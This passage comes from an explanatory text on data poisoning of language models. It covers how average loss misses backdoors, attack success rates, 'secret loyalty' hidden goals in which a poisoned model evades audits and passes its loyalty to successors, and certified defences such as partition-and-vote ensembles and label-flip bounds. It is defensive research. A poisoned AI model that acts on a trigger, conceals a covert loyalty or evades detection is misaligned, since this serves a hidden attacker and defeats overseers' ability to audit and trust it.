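The average next-token loss can miss a backdoor because triggered prompts are rare, as the small bank's mail was in the earlier spam example. The average also measures harm within a single answer poorly. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) contrast advice to clean a surface using bleach and water with advice to mix bleach and ammonia, which is dangerous. Suppose poison lowers the probability of the one crucial word in a 100-token answer from 0.9 to 0.01. The log loss on that word rises by about 4.5, but the average over the answer rises by only 0.045, and a harmless rewording could raise it much more.

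A more suitable loss depends on the whole response. Fendley and colleagues describe an attacker's goal as a function of the output, such as whether it contains an insult. The attack success rate is then the share of triggered prompts whose responses have the property the attacker wants. This is an average 0-1 loss over triggered rather than ordinary prompts. Souly and colleagues also report how often the model behaves normally without the trigger and with a similar but incorrect one, since a backdoor that anything can set off would be easy to notice.

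A success rate also depends on the number of attempts. Hu and colleagues count a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 responses contains the command, because an attacker may have many attempts and need only one to succeed. If each response independently has a 1% chance of containing the command, about 27.5% of prompts will count as successes. The same model therefore has a success rate of 1% with one response per prompt and about 27.5% with 32, so the number of responses determines whether the rate exceeds a threshold of 10%.

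Ordinary benchmarks did not reveal these backdoors. After pretraining, the poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5% on general tests, and the unpoisoned one averaged 58.3%. The backdoors' success rate does reveal them, but only a tester who knows the trigger can measure it. Because that rate covers only one poisoned set and a chosen group of prompts, it is a lower bound on the worst-case loss.

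### A threshold for hidden goals

Some attacks could succeed through a single action. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough note from a research organisation, is mainly about secret loyalties, where a model covertly advances someone's interests. The model may do this all the time or only after seeing a password. In one scenario, a secretly loyal model carries out AI research and passes its loyalty on to its successors. The note proposes experiments in which the attacker wins if the model avoids detection and carries out the undesirable behaviour in deployment.

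This criterion suggests a loss of 1 if both things happen at any time during deployment, and 0 otherwise. The threshold then limits the probability of even one undetected act. If a deployed model has a million independent opportunities to cause a disaster, keeping the total probability below 1% requires a probability below about one in 100 million at each opportunity. A test with 1,000 prompts and no failures can only rule out rates above about 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

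The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because a model with a hidden goal might act on it only when the stakes are high. Any threshold on the average over typical prompts would then be too lenient. A better definition would use the worst case over a set of high-stakes situations, but the defender has to specify that set without knowing every situation the model will encounter.

A password could be any string, and some strings may make even a cleanly trained model misbehave. Robustness would then be 0 even without any poisoning, as with the sticker on the stop sign. The definition can avoid this by counting only prompts on which the cleanly trained model behaves acceptably.

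The attacker must also avoid detection, as in the game of Christiano and colleagues, so the result depends on both the learner and the audit. Forethought expects the attacker to be in a much stronger position against companies that only test the finished model than against those that keep a tamper-proof record of all training data. A tolerance figure for hidden goals would therefore have to specify the audit as well as the attacker's budget.

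### Certificates for fine-tuning and adaptation

Exact certificates are infeasible for models of this size, but some sound ones now cover parts of post-training. Ghitu and Wicker define two properties for generated text. A response is stable at budget b if no poisoned set within the budget changes any of its tokens. It is valid if no such set makes the model produce a specified harmful text. They certify both properties by partition and vote, measuring the budget by symmetric distance.

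Suppose ten models vote on the next word, six for "water", four for "soap" and none for "ammonia". Switching two votes from "water" to "soap" changes the word, so stability tolerates at most one changed vote. An attacker needs four votes to make "ammonia" win, for example three from "water" and one from "soap", which leaves those two words with three each. Validity therefore tolerates three changed votes. The validity guarantee covers only the wording the defender specifies, so a paraphrase needs its own certificate.

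In a longer response, a changed token affects every token after it. Ghitu and Wicker therefore have the models vote on one token at a time, and every model continues from the winning token. As long as no earlier token has changed, only the poison in each part of the training data can change the next vote. The smallest certificate among the first L tokens then holds for all L together.

One test of ensembles as a defense against poisoning used a language model with about a billion parameters, which learned to choose among 150 software tools. The 50,000 fine-tuning examples were divided into 500 parts, and a separate model was trained on each. The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the original model. For the median test prompt, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the ensemble call a different valid tool. On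 one graphics processor, a response took 150 seconds instead of 0.3, though running the models in parallel would remove most of the delay.

Results for preference data were weaker. With 20 parts and a plain vote, the first token provably stayed the same under nine changes in 10% to 46% of responses, depending on the model. A run-off raised this to between 42% and 62%, but the certified text still averaged only about one token. In a separate experiment, Ghitu and Wicker used a known attack to poison 10% of the preference data, which is more than the certificates cover. Voting reduced the attack's highest success rate from 48.9% to 5.7%.

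Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, certify a single model instead of an ensemble. Their attacker may reverse up to K of N preferences, so that training favours the answers people rejected in those pairs. They assume the model scores answers by a weighted sum of fixed features. Reversing a preference then shifts its contribution to the training gradient by a vector that does not depend on the current weights. The defender can therefore compute this vector's length for each pair before training and discard the K pairs with the longest vectors.

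If s is the largest value left, the gradient under any permitted attack differs from the clean one by at most

(K·s + sum of the K discarded values)/N + K·s/(N − K).

With N = 10,000, K = 100, s = 0.1 and discarded values of 0.2, this comes to about 0.004. The fraction over N covers the effect of discarding data, and the last term covers the attack that remains. Dividing the total by a measure of the loss function's curvature gives a bound on how far the trained weights can move. The bound is 0.4 with a curvature of 0.01, but 40 with a curvature of 0.0001, which may be too loose to be useful. Yang and colleagues also assume that training stays within a bounded region. Their guarantee limits the distance from the cleanly trained model but not the harm in the model's answers.

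Other certificates cover adaptation from a few examples. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (Lai, Xue and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for models such as CLIP, which learns from pairs of images and captions. The method classifies a new image by comparing it with a few labelled examples of each class and with the class name. It discards the largest and smallest distances to the examples and averages the rest.

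If the distances to five examples are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the average without the smallest and largest is 0.33. An attacker who controls one of the five can only move this average between 0.27 and 0.4, however extreme the poisoned example is. The prediction is safe if no permitted attack can bring another class closer. On one image benchmark, Lai and colleagues certified 92% of test images as correctly classified when an attacker could replace any three examples. An earlier method that ignored the class names certified 70%.

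All these certificates take the pretrained model as given, so they don't cover pretraining, the stage that uses the most text from the open web. If poisoned pretraining data planted a backdoor, every fine-tuned copy in an ensemble would start with it. The copies might then vote unanimously for the attacker's answer, which would receive the largest possible certificate.

Partition and vote could in principle cover pretraining as well. To certify even a unanimous vote against 250 inserted documents, a defender would need about 500 models, each pretrained on its own part of the data. Splitting the 260 billion tokens used to train the 13-billion-parameter model into 500 parts would leave 520 million tokens in each. At the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter that Souly and colleagues used, each part could train a model with 26 million parameters, one five-hundredth of the original size.
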